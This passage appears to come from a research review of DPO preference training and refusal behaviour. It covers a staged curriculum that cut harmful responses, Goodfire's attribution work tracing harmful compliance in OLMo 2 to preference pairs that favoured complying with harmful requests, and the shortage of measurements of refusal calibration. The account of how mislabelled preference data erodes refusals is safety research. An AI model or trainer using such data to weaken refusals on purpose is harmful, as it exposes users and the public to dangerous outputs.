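The full method reduced harmful responses by 13.6 points compared with standard DPO, but it raised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source by only one to three points. Models that rank familiar pairs almost equally well can therefore behave very differently on unfamiliar prompts, which is consistent with the within-prompt argument. The reduction was larger for categories of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, where harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with a fall from 16.5% to 4.4% for the others.

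Part of the benefit may come from a weaker pull towards the original model. Each stage replaces the reference model, so the policy can move away from a new starting point. If the target change in log-ratio is the same in each of three stages, the total is what a single stage would produce with β divided by three. The final gap between chosen and rejected responses was about 2.5 times as large as under standard DPO. None of the baselines used a smaller β, so the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the staged order. Training on the growing pool with a fixed reference model produced most of the reduction, which suggests that order matters too.

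The low over-refusal is harder to reconcile with the within-prompt argument. The dataset had no pairs in which an answer was preferred to a refusal on a harmless prompt, yet refusals of safe XSTest prompts stayed at or near zero. The starting models may have lost their tendency to refuse. Another possible reason is that a safe response can give harmless advice instead of refusing, which also means that a harmful response rate of 9.9% doesn't reveal the refusal rate.

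In single runs with Qwen3 models, the curriculum's advantage over standard DPO on unfamiliar prompts grew with model size, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. Standard DPO did worse as the models grew, while the curriculum kept harmful responses between 2% and 8%. When Kumar and colleagues used the original models with their safety training intact, harmful responses were already rare, so the curriculum could remove only a few. Earlier safety training can therefore matter more than the details of the preference stage.

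Wrong labels can undo some of that earlier training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied with them more often after DPO, though only in one kind of context. It compares the accompanying change in the model's activations with the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair. In many of the pairs that matched best, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the 30,000 best matches from about 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without harming performance on XSTest. Swapping the labels on those matches instead reduced it by 78%.

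Here DPO learned the preferences in the labels, so the fault was in the data. The results still support the premise about shared features, because a small part of the dataset changed behaviour on prompts outside it, and some prompts that the model began to comply with were most similar to training pairs that favoured refusal. The problem occurs with more than one dataset. Goodfire reports that DPO on two open preference datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. Ai2, which publishes Dolci, says that Goodfire traced part of this regression to pairs whose preferred response encouraged compliance. Better pairs can also make up for a smaller dataset. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs gave better safety results for Llama-3.1-8B than DPO on the larger original preference set.

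### The shortage of calibration measurements

Few studies measure the calibration of refusals, and none of the comparisons above plots a model's probability of refusing against how often refusal was right. Harm rates and over-refusal rates on separate benchmarks can't replace such a plot, because they don't show how a model treats prompts that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless.

The closest measurements concern missing knowledge. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) estimates the probability of refusing a factual question from 100 sampled responses, then tests whether the model refuses more often on questions it would get wrong. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests models on questions that the supplied documents may not answer. It measures expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The error was between 0.23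 and 0.52 for refusals and between 0.41 and 0.58 for answers. Stated confidence isn't the probability of refusing, though, and neither study examines how DPO affects calibration.

A different benchmark with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2026), argues that refusal rates on biological research prompts can rank models misleadingly. It first tested 19 models on 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Seven of them refused between 9% and 73% of these prompts. For such a model, a low refusal rate on legitimate research questions means little, because the model also fails to refuse when it should.

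The probability of refusal is hard to measure. With 100 samples per prompt, the standard error can reach five percentage points. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids sampling by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals. This misses refusals worded differently, and after DPO the total could fall just because probability has moved to wordings that aren't on the list. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of the opening "I can't" as a stand-in for a model's tendency to refuse. That opening accounted for about 88% of the refusals in its data, but a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one only 76% of the time. Such a measure can help rank prompts, but it can't show whether a model's refusal probabilities are calibrated.

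To test this directly, researchers could collect prompts on which reviewers disagree and record the share who would refuse each one. They could then train copies of one model on the same prompts with DPO at several values of β and with SFT, and sample many responses to both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. If a small β were the main problem, DPO's refusal probabilities would be too extreme on both sets, and multiplying the change in log-odds from the reference model by β would correct them. If the model had learned the wrong features, that correction would work only on the familiar prompts.
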